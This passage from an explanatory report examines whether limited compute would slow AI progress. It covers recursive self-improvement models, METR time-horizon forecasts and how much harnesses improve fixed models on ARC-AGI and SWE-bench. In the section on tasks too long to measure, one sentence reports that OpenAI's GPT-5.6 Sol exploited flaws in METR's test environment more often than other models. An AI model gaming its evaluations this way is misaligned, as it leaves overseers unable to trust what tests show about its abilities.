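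The figures for 2023 depend on extrapolating to runs a million times larger than the smallest in the fit. Gundlach and colleagues also found little published work on how to train large LSTMs well, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. Raising or lowering the difference between the two trends by 25% still left most of the gain dependent on scale. Their reconstruction remains 6.5 times short of 22,000, and it stops before reasoning models.

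Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that past progress favoured large runs but doubt that it had to. They illustrate the worst case with the formula capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further has no effect. Developers may have found algorithms that favour large runs because they were expanding compute and so had reason to look for them. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

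### Small experiments and better designs

Tom Davidson argues against an early compute limit in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He asks how much faster algorithms could improve if a developer had unlimited research labour but no additional compute. In the constant-elasticity formula, with both inputs set to 1 at the start, the maximum speed is a^(1/ρ) times today's. Davidson gives compute and labour equal weight. The last column shows the same calculation with two thirds of the weight on compute:

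| σ | ρ | Maximum speed, equal weights | Maximum speed, two thirds on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.0 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 5.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times | 7.6 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 times | 58 times |

The second row matches an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and Epoch AI had used it to argue that an explosion would soon fizzle out. Davidson considers a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful. Unlimited researchers could come up with better ideas, run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software. A washing-machine factory would gain much less from similar efforts. He therefore expects σ to be between about 0.83 and 1.

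The weights matter almost as much as σ, though. According to Cunningham and colleagues, when a developer minimises costs, an input's share of spending shows how much a small increase in that input would help. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the rest is compute, the last column applies, and a σ of 0.83 would give a maximum of 7.6, which Davidson finds implausible. He could reply that σ must be higher still, but his argument depends on a judgement about the maximum speed, which nobody has measured.

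His objections to borrowing σ from other industries are stronger. Those estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by many powers of ten. Most cover short periods, which makes σ look too low, and fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. The estimates also don't account for how good the workers are. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

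When better algorithms make training twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability. But the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't increase, because the largest training runs use the better algorithms too. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller runs. He adds that over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, so the world could run far fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving.

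Gundlach and colleagues' work bears on both replies. They detected the transformer's growing advantage by comparing models of several sizes, all under 30 million parameters, which suggests that small experiments can reveal a gain that depends on scale. But they tested an invention that everyone already knew was important, and a laboratory would have to test thousands of uncertain ideas this way. Davidson's point about the past decade is weaker if much of the measured progress came from larger training runs. The number of researchers also grew quickly in those years, so it is hard to say how much a shortage of experiments may have slowed progress.

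Forethought's essay puts the chance of a software explosion despite limited compute at 10 to 40%. Davidson defines this as effective training compute rising at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. He expects limited compute to matter only in the later stages. With equal weights on labour and compute, a thousandfold increase in research labour would speed up progress about 32-fold if σ is 1 and about 10-fold if σ is 0.83. At that point, limited compute would already reduce the possible speed-up by about two thirds, although a tenfold acceleration would still be enormous.

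### Steps that have to follow one another

A laboratory with enough chips for every experiment would still have to wait for results, because part of any training run consists of calculations that depend on earlier ones. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this the serial depth of experiments. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but shortening a single chain of calculations requires better technology, such as faster chips.

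Suppose a better training method takes ten rounds of work to find, and each round consists of two weeks of thinking and a one-week experiment. The project lasts 30 weeks. If AI systems could do all the thinking instantly, it would still last ten weeks, so progress would be at most three times as fast. Adding more AI systems would not help unless they could shorten the experiments or reduce the number of rounds. A laboratory could not skip the rounds by trying everything at once, because there are too many possibilities. As Trammell points out, a model with 10 trillion parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions even if each parameter is a single bit.

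Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, because a second team that discovers the same algorithm adds almost nothing, unlike a second factory, which doubles output. AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. But copies of one model also share its biases, so they may all overlook the same idea.

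In his model, useful research effort is the lesser of the available research inputs and the amount of research that existing tools can divide up, coordinate and recombine. Standard models leave out the tools. If the tools improve at least as fast as research inputs grow, the standard models still hold. If they improve more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research raises the growth rate but doesn't make it keep rising indefinitely.

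This limit is separate from a shortage of compute, because more chips would relieve the shortage but wouldn't shorten the sequence of steps. Davidson's small experiments could help with both, since a smaller run on the same chips usually finishes sooner. Trammell doesn't estimate how tight the limit is, and says researchers have barely studied it.

### Evidence from 2026

Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents a well-defined research problem and measuring how much faster they solve it. His example is NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a related experiment in July 2026. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, an agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending on the agent and its experiments. Human contributors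 needed about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly.

The agent probably plateaued because it ran out of good ideas, not because it lacked near-frontier compute, since experiments on such a small model don't need much compute. The result is therefore weak evidence about σ, though it suggests that thousands of copies of that agent would have been a poor substitute for human researchers. The result also comes from a single run, and a more capable model might get much further.

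Work on NanoGPT also supports the idea that researchers can adapt to small runs. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 by 2026. That is a factor of about 2.5 a year, measured against a fixed target that is now very small. Gundlach and colleagues use a different period and target, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but rapid progress evidently doesn't require an ever larger target.

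OpenAI's use of compute is harder to interpret. The company said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. It evidently considered AI labour worth diverting chips from other research. But it didn't give the initial share, which could have been as low as 0.1%, rising to 10%. The shift would make sense if AI labour can replace experiments, but also if OpenAI had been short of people to prepare and analyse them.

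Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the 2025 estimates inconclusive. They write that laboratories would ideally give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. A cheaper version would use AI labour, and the cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

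Doubling the number of researchers would be a weak test of σ. In the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights, it raises research effort by 47% if σ is 2.58 and by 33% if σ is 0.5, and managers could hardly tell the two apart. Ten times as many researchers would raise effort 4.6-fold in the first case and 1.8-fold in the second. Laboratories could run ten times as many AI researchers for such an experiment, though few could hire that many more people.

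## AI task length if compute growth slows

Training compute has grown fivefold a year, but lead times, cash and chip supply could all slow that growth. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) worked out how much that would slow AI progress, measured by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. In their model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of task length.

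### METR's time horizon

METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a collection, most of which involve programming or research. It then runs an AI system on the tasks and fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. One way to write such a curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

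where t is the human time, k sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. With h at 60 minutes and k at 1, the system completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% reliability is therefore 15 minutes. These lengths refer to the human's time, and the system itself may need only a few minutes.

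From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew exponentially. Two steady trends aren't enough to establish whether one depends on the other, so Whitfill and colleagues use assumptions about how AI progress works to argue for the link.

### From compute to task length

Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

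Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, E is experimental compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms act like extra training compute, so A · C is the effective compute of a training run. F can be any smooth function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation resembles the one Whitfill and Wu used for algorithm research, with 1 − β in place of φ. Experimental compute is now the only input, though. If β is above 0, improvements get harder to find.

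The result follows in four steps, with g for a continuous growth rate:

1. A and C multiply, so their growth rates add up. Effective compute grows at g_A + g_C.
2. Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. The horizon then grows at γ · (g_A + g_C).
3. Dividing the second equation by A shows that g_A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. If algorithms improve too quickly for the available experiments, A^β outgrows E^λ and progress slows down. If they improve too slowly, progress speeds up. The two balance when β · g_A = λ · g_E, so g_A settles at (λ/β) · g_E.
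4. If developers divide compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, both grow at the rate of total research and development (R&D) compute, g.

Together these give

g_Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

The horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so within this model γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, the horizon's growth rate will remain a fixed multiple of compute's growth rate.

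Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite a value of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these numbers, doubling training compute without changing the algorithms lengthens the horizon by 37%. If experimental compute doubles as well, the gain eventually reaches 85%. They expect algorithms to adjust within months, and their model leaves out the time needed to train and release the next AI system.

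### What a slowdown does

Suppose compute grows 5 times a year and the horizon doubles every seven months. Compute growth then falls to about 2.2 times a year. That is the square root of 5, so compute doubles half as often:

| | Before the slowdown | After the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of compute per year | 5 times | 2.2 times |
| Doublings of compute per year | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Doublings of the horizon per year | 1.7 | 0.86 |
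| Doubling time of the horizon | 7 months | 14 months |
| A one-hour horizon after five years | 380 hours | 20 hours |

In both columns, the horizon doubles 0.74 times for each doubling of compute, so its growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute acted as a cap, a slowdown would have no effect until the horizon reached the cap, and after that the horizon would grow at the same rate as compute. In this model, every change in compute growth affects the horizon within months. If compute stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year.

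### A test on two families of models

If γ is constant, a graph of log horizon against log training compute should be a straight line for models built with the same algorithms. Better algorithms should shift the line up without changing its slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but share nearly the same training methods.

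They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. This gave 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude in training compute. They let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own level but fitted one slope to all of them. The slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

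The line flattened for the largest models. One reason may be that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less text per parameter. The developers of the models in METR's series probably kept that ratio closer to constant. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the least compute that, according to the Chinchilla formula, could have predicted text as accurately. This raised the R² to 0.949.

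Some flattening remained, and the fit improved again, to 0.972, when they let γ fall as compute grows. They don't consider the test decisive, since it covers only two families. It also tests only the first equation. Algorithms hardly differ within a family, so the data can't show whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. Both families date from 2024 and lack the reasoning training that developers have relied on since.

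### Forecasts from OpenAI's spending plans

For the forecast, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025 using tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For later years they used OpenAI's own spending forecast to 2030, as *The Information* reported it in September 2025, and assumed that price-performance would improve as before. On this path, compute keeps close to its old growth rate until about 2028 and then slows:

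| Milestone | Delay relative to the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability, if γ falls as compute grows | 7 years |

Distant milestones are delayed most because more of the doublings needed to reach them fall in the slow period. In the earlier example, each doubling after the slowdown takes seven months longer. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, it needs two more doublings to reach the same task length, adding 14 months to the delay. Whitfill and colleagues describe the forecast as mainly illustrative.

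OpenAI has since raised its spending plans. Between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, it raised its forecast for 2028 cash burn from $47 billion to $85 billion, according to The Decoder. In February 2026, it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030, according to The Manila Times' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026). A later presentation put the figure for 2026 to 2030 at $856 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*.

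In the model, a larger spending total speeds up progress for long only if it makes spending grow faster. As a rough check, suppose both plans start from the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend in 2026 and grow at a constant rate. Spending then grows by a factor of 1.45 a year under the February plan and 1.64 under the later one. If price-performance also improves by a factor of 1.45 a year, compute grows by a factor of 2.1 a year under the February plan and 2.4 under the later one. With fivefold annual compute growth, the horizon doubles every seven months. It would double every 15 months under the February plan and every 13 under the later one, so the later plan reduces the slowdown but doesn't prevent it.

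That estimate could be off in either direction. The $856 billion covers running models as well as training them, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*, so R&D compute could grow faster or slower than the total. OpenAI is on track to run through by 2028 the $122 billion it raised in March, and the later years of the plan depend on new funding. Even if OpenAI slowed down, another developer could still set the record for task length.

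### Adding researchers to the model

The most important assumption is that experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress. This makes sense if researchers always have more ideas than chips to test them on, but it rules out the possibility that AI researchers speed up progress without more chips.

Whitfill and colleagues tried a version in which research effort is E^(1−α) · L^α, where L is the number of human researchers. This sets the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour at 1. They set α to 0.67, which gives labour two thirds of the weight, and assumed that OpenAI's staff grows by a factor of 1.6 a year. Halving compute growth then lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. In the example, the doubling time would rise to just under 13 months instead of 14.

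Labour makes so little difference because the staff grows slowly. With the same numbers, the research workforce would have to grow about eightfold a year to make up for the whole slowdown in the example. No company could hire people that quickly, but the number of AI systems doing research might grow at that rate. The forecast is therefore much more secure if humans do most of the research. If spending growth slows for chips and staff together, the result is again close to the original model's.

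### Faster growth since 2024

The clearest challenge to the forecast so far is a speed-up. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated the horizons of 14 models again. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, GPT-5 had 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had 320. The last column of this table gives the compute growth that would explain each of the new doubling times, if fivefold growth goes with the trend since 2019:

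| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Compute growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 5 times a year |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 11 times a year |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 35 times a year |

Compute didn't grow anywhere near 35 times a year, so something other than the growth of total compute must have contributed.

Steady algorithmic progress seems too slow to explain an 89-day doubling time. With γ at 0.454 and training compute growing fivefold a year, algorithms would have to improve more than a hundredfold a year. When Whitfill and colleagues solved their equations for algorithmic progress, they got about 3.5 times a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 37. Reasoning training may have brought a large one-time gain, or it may have raised γ, so that each increase in effective compute now lengthens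 the horizon by more. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in METR's series to October 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Developers may also have moved compute into reasoning training from a very small base, which lets it grow faster than total compute until it takes up a large share.

Part of the apparent speed-up comes from METR's choice of tasks. Its new set of tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Even with the old tasks, horizons have doubled much faster since 2024 than before. In March, METR (2026) reported that it had corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling.

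METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and judged that its AI had been improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that they ruled out more computing power as the cause, which would contradict the assumption that compute alone drives algorithmic progress. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

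### Tasks too long to measure well

METR's task collection was too easy for the newest systems almost as soon as it was finished, and METR (2026) called it nearly saturated in February. METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating. The model exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same setup.

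METR added much longer tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe the capabilities relevant to AI R&D as increasingly hard to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites *The Information* in reporting that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete about a week of human work on the new tasks, and that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, AI would complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability around the middle of 2027, about two years earlier than on the trend that Whitfill and colleagues extrapolated, and before compute growth slows in their forecast.

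Testing the model properly would require a clear change in compute growth and a precise measure of its effect. In the earlier example, the horizon grows by a factor of 1.8 in a year with the slowdown and 3.3 without it. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon alone, from 170 to 729 minutes, is wider than that difference. To detect such a slowdown, METR would need several years of data or many more long tasks with measured human times.

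The effect of compute growth on task length may also depend on the kind of task. Systems do best on work that a computer can check automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff didn't find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real tasks inside AI companies is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Estimates from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend. Doubling compute may therefore lengthen the everyday research tasks that AI can complete by much less than it lengthens the tasks AI can complete in METR's tests.

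## Applications built on slower hardware and models

Most firms that build applications can change their own software every week, but they neither make chips nor train frontier models, so those layers improve on other firms' schedules. If chips and models stopped improving, an application could improve only as far as better software allowed. Hardware was the slow layer in older uses of computers, such as chess and weather forecasting, where some records go back to the 1950s.

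### Five uses of computing power

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected such records for chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding (predicting a protein's shape) and oil exploration. For each field they fitted a line to performance against the logarithm of computing power, and calculated how much of the variation in performance the line explained:

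| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained | Growth of computing power per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 38% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 95% |
| Weather, three to seven days ahead | Error falls by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73 to 94% | 51% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% | 145% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 70% |

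Each step of the same size takes ten times as much computing power as the one before. In weather forecasting, halving the size of the model's grid cells in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation. Forecasters would like cells one kilometre wide and a more detailed atmosphere, which would take about 2,000 times as much computation. At the growth rate in the table, they would wait about 18 years.

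Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Ten times the computing power adds about 240 points to a chess program's rating, which multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about four. The number of times the odds double is about 0.6 times the number of times computing power doubles, so chess is a case of proportional dependence.

The percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Computing power and algorithms improved over the same decades, so a line fitted to computing power alone also includes gains from algorithms. Thompson and colleagues accept including gains from algorithms that developers needed to use the extra power. As evidence that the link is causal, they cite engineers' direct tests, such as letting a weather model run longer, and the hundreds of millions of dollars that owners paid for these systems. Some of the data are also sparse.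 Of about 200 papers on protein folding, only five gave enough detail about computing, and BP was the only one of four oil companies with usable records.

Chess suggests that better software can make up for much slower hardware. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, was a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second. Thompson and colleagues cite a calculation by Hippke that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single PC from 1994. But programmers took decades to develop such software, and they had much faster machines to test it on.

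### Applications with their own chips

Computing power doesn't get cheaper at the same rate for everyone. Thompson and Spanuth argue in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2018) that applications are separating into a fast lane and a slow lane. For decades, almost all applications ran on the same general-purpose processors. Sales paid for better processors, which attracted more buyers and so funded further improvements. Growth in performance per dollar then slowed from 48% a year between 2000 and 2004 to less than 10% a year after 2008.

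A specialised chip does fewer things in exchange for a one-time jump in speed. If the jump is tenfold, general-purpose chips that improve 48% a year catch up in about six years, but at 10% a year they need about 24, so the specialised chip has much longer to pay for itself. Every buyer who switches also takes away money that would have funded better general-purpose chips. Those chips then improve even more slowly, which gives the next buyer a reason to switch.

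Deep learning and Bitcoin mining moved to specialised chips early. Other applications can't do the same, either because their calculations don't suit a specialised design or because one would cost too much. The chess figures imply that, on a fixed budget, hardware that improves 48% a year adds about 41 Elo points a year, and hardware that improves 10% a year adds 10.

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, which fits the fast lane. The figure for the slow lane is less certain because it comes from official price statistics, and Thompson and colleagues later found that indexes of this kind didn't even roughly match the actual costs of chess and Go systems.

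### What software can add to a fixed model

An AI application uses its model through a harness, also called a scaffold. This software gives the model its instructions, runs the tools it calls and controls how much of the earlier work goes into the model's input. A developer can improve the application without changing the model by adding tools, such as a calculator or a web browser, or by having the harness split a task into steps.

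The developer can also use more computation on each answer. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of including at least one success. The application benefits only if it can identify a correct one, which is easy for a program with good tests but hard for a legal opinion.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such gains on a common scale, the compute-equivalent gain. They define it in four steps:

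1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Add the improvement and measure again.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model would need to reach the new score without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Toolformer, for example, was a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On questions about facts, mathematics and dates it beat GPT-3, which had taken over 20 times as much compute to train. The compute-equivalent gain on those questions was therefore more than 20. Davidson and colleagues calculated similar figures from other published results:

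| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| An agent that tries and revises solutions (LATS) | Over 10 on programming | About 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematics | 200 times |

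Training compute has grown fivefold a year, so a gain equivalent to ten times the compute is worth ln 10 / ln 5 = 1.43 years of growth, or about 17 months. An application with such a gain performs as well today as the plain model would in 17 months, at least on the tasks where the gain applies. After this one-time head start, the application improves only as fast as the model unless its developers find something new.

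Three tenfold gains in five years would equal a 1,000-fold increase in compute if they multiplied fully, compared with 3,125-fold from compute growth itself. The combined gain would probably be smaller, because improvements often overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found for training algorithms. Davidson and colleagues didn't know how large the combined gain would be, and they ran no experiments of their own. Their figures are now mainly of historical interest. Developers have since trained models to reason step by step without being told to, so that gain now comes from the model instead of the application.

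### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules and goals an AI system has to work out while playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the same model on the same day in September 2026. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets long.

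The headline scores also differ in how much Astra reasoned. At equal settings, the gap is between 36 and 81 points. Some of the results, with the total cost of each test, were:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Software can evidently make a very large difference to what the same model achieves, and the better harness was also cheaper. But an application developer shouldn't expect to gain 36 points over an ordinary product. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with their earlier reasoning available, according to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), so the Provider Adapter mostly restores normal working conditions. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to compare all models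 through the same minimal interface.

OpenAI had made the same two changes for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while producing a sixth as much output. Better memory therefore helped both models and helped Astra more, although the two tests used different games.

Some headlines compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparison combines the effects of a new model and new software. In the Standard harness, switching from Sol to Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%.

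### A record that lasted days

ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, consists of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that an independent researcher built from existing models. It collects up to 29 solutions from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models. Some models work from text, some work from an image, and some write a program. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read the solutions and their reasoning and pick the two best, since the benchmark allows two guesses.

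The system solved 72.9% of the puzzles, compared with 54.2% for the best single model. It led the verified leaderboard when ARC Prize announced the result on 3 February 2026, but a new Google model passed it within days.

Land's lead reflects higher spending as well as clever software. His system cost $38.99 per puzzle, about 20 times as much as GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, which solved 52.9%. Failed requests to OpenAI's servers probably inflated his system's cost. On the public puzzles, the judging step solved only 7 more of 167 test cases than a majority vote would have, so most of the lead probably came from making many attempts in different ways.

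Google's result doesn't show that Land's method had stopped working. Testing that would require running his system on the newer model. Land expects it to score higher with stronger models, but with a smaller lead over the best of them. The episode is better evidence of how quickly models catch up, since Land submitted the system on 15 December 2025 and model developers made up its lead of almost 19 points in about two months.

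### Harnesses for programming

Researchers have compared harnesses most carefully in programming. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs to fix. They also repeated identical runs, because a model may solve a task once and fail it the next time.

Rerunning the same model in the same harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks. Switching the harness also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. The weakest model solved 10 of the tasks and the strongest solved 38, but most models solved only a few more or fewer in a different harness. On a set of 445 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only one tool, differed by an average of 0.2 points.

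With one Qwen model, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two, apparently because it didn't let the model continue answers that reached the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. The choice of harness had a larger effect on cost, which differed between harnesses by a factor of three to four for one model.

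Other tests had similar results. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that none of three fuller harnesses beat a minimal one with any of four models. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which ran three open models in three harnesses, the choice of task explained 32% of the variation in results, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The model's share would have been larger if the test had included much weaker models.

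Harness developers nevertheless release new versions often. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) counted between 1.5 and 18 releases a week in five projects. They then tested 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, on 50 tasks with the same model. Later releases didn't solve significantly more tasks, but they used nearly twice as many tokens. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5's result on the 45 hard tasks changed by at most one task when it ran in a year-old release of Claude Code.

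Thus, a layer with a cycle time of days had almost no measurable growth of its own. But tests with 45 or 50 tasks can easily miss an improvement of a few points, and they don't measure new features or better security.

Harnesses matter more when something else limits the model. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to about 20,000 tokens of context. A harness that shortened old tool results and intervened when the work stalled raised the average score from 28% to 49%. With ample context, the model scored about the same with or without that harness on two of three benchmarks. *Self-Harness* (2026) reports a larger gain, from 44.4% to 85.0%, for one model on the AppWorld benchmark after an automatic search for a better harness.

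A developer who can also retrain the model may have better options. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), AI agents tried to improve a small system. Changing only the harness raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 32.9% to 38.0%. An agent that could also change the training raised it to 51.7% without changing the harness.

### When the next model arrives

If stronger models need less help, the gains from a harness should shrink with each generation. The evidence is mixed. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) found that added software helped the weaker of two models far more and sometimes made the stronger one worse. But *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found no such decline on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. On the benchmark's second difficulty level, Opus, the most capable Claude model tested, was the most sensitive to the choice of harness.

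Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*, followed a benchmark of command-line tasks through four of Google's Gemini models. For each model, an AI system tuned the harness in two ways. It either started from a plain harness or continued from the one it had tuned for the previous model, with a record of which changes had worked:

| Model | Plain harness | Tuned from the plain harness | Tuned from the previous model's harness |
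|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 21.4% | 22.4% (with the record only) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.2% | 73.3% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.2% | 88.9% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 89.7% | 95.6% | 94.8% |

Tuning the harness added 2 to 7 points for every model. Switching from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash added 52, so a developer who had spent the time between them tuning the harness would have fallen far behind one who waited for the newer model. Later model upgrades added much less. Gemini 3.8 Flash with a tuned harness scored slightly above Gemini 4 Argon with a plain one, and tuning the plain harness removed more than half of Argon's failures. Each score comes from a single tuning run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

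The tuned harnesses in the last column kept their value partly because Yu and colleagues tuned them again for each model. When the team moved harnesses tuned for Claude Opus 5.5 to Gemini 3.8 Flash without retuning them, the results were worse than with a plain harness in all four fields tested, by 0.6 to 5.5 points.

Other harnesses have still helped when moved to a different model. *HarnessCompass* (2026) tuned a harness for GPT-5.4 that, without further changes, raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.0% to 73.8%. In a small test in *TTHE* (2026), a harness developed with a DeepSeek model raised GPT-5.5's score from 36% to 68%. A harness that fixes a general problem, such as lost information, should help many models, but one that works around a single model's quirks may hinder the next.

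*DarwinX* (2026), another project that searches for better harnesses automatically, lists as an open question how much of a harness carries over to a new model. The answer determines whether developers can reuse their tuning work for several model generations or must repeat it with every release.

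## Firms and economies with uneven progress

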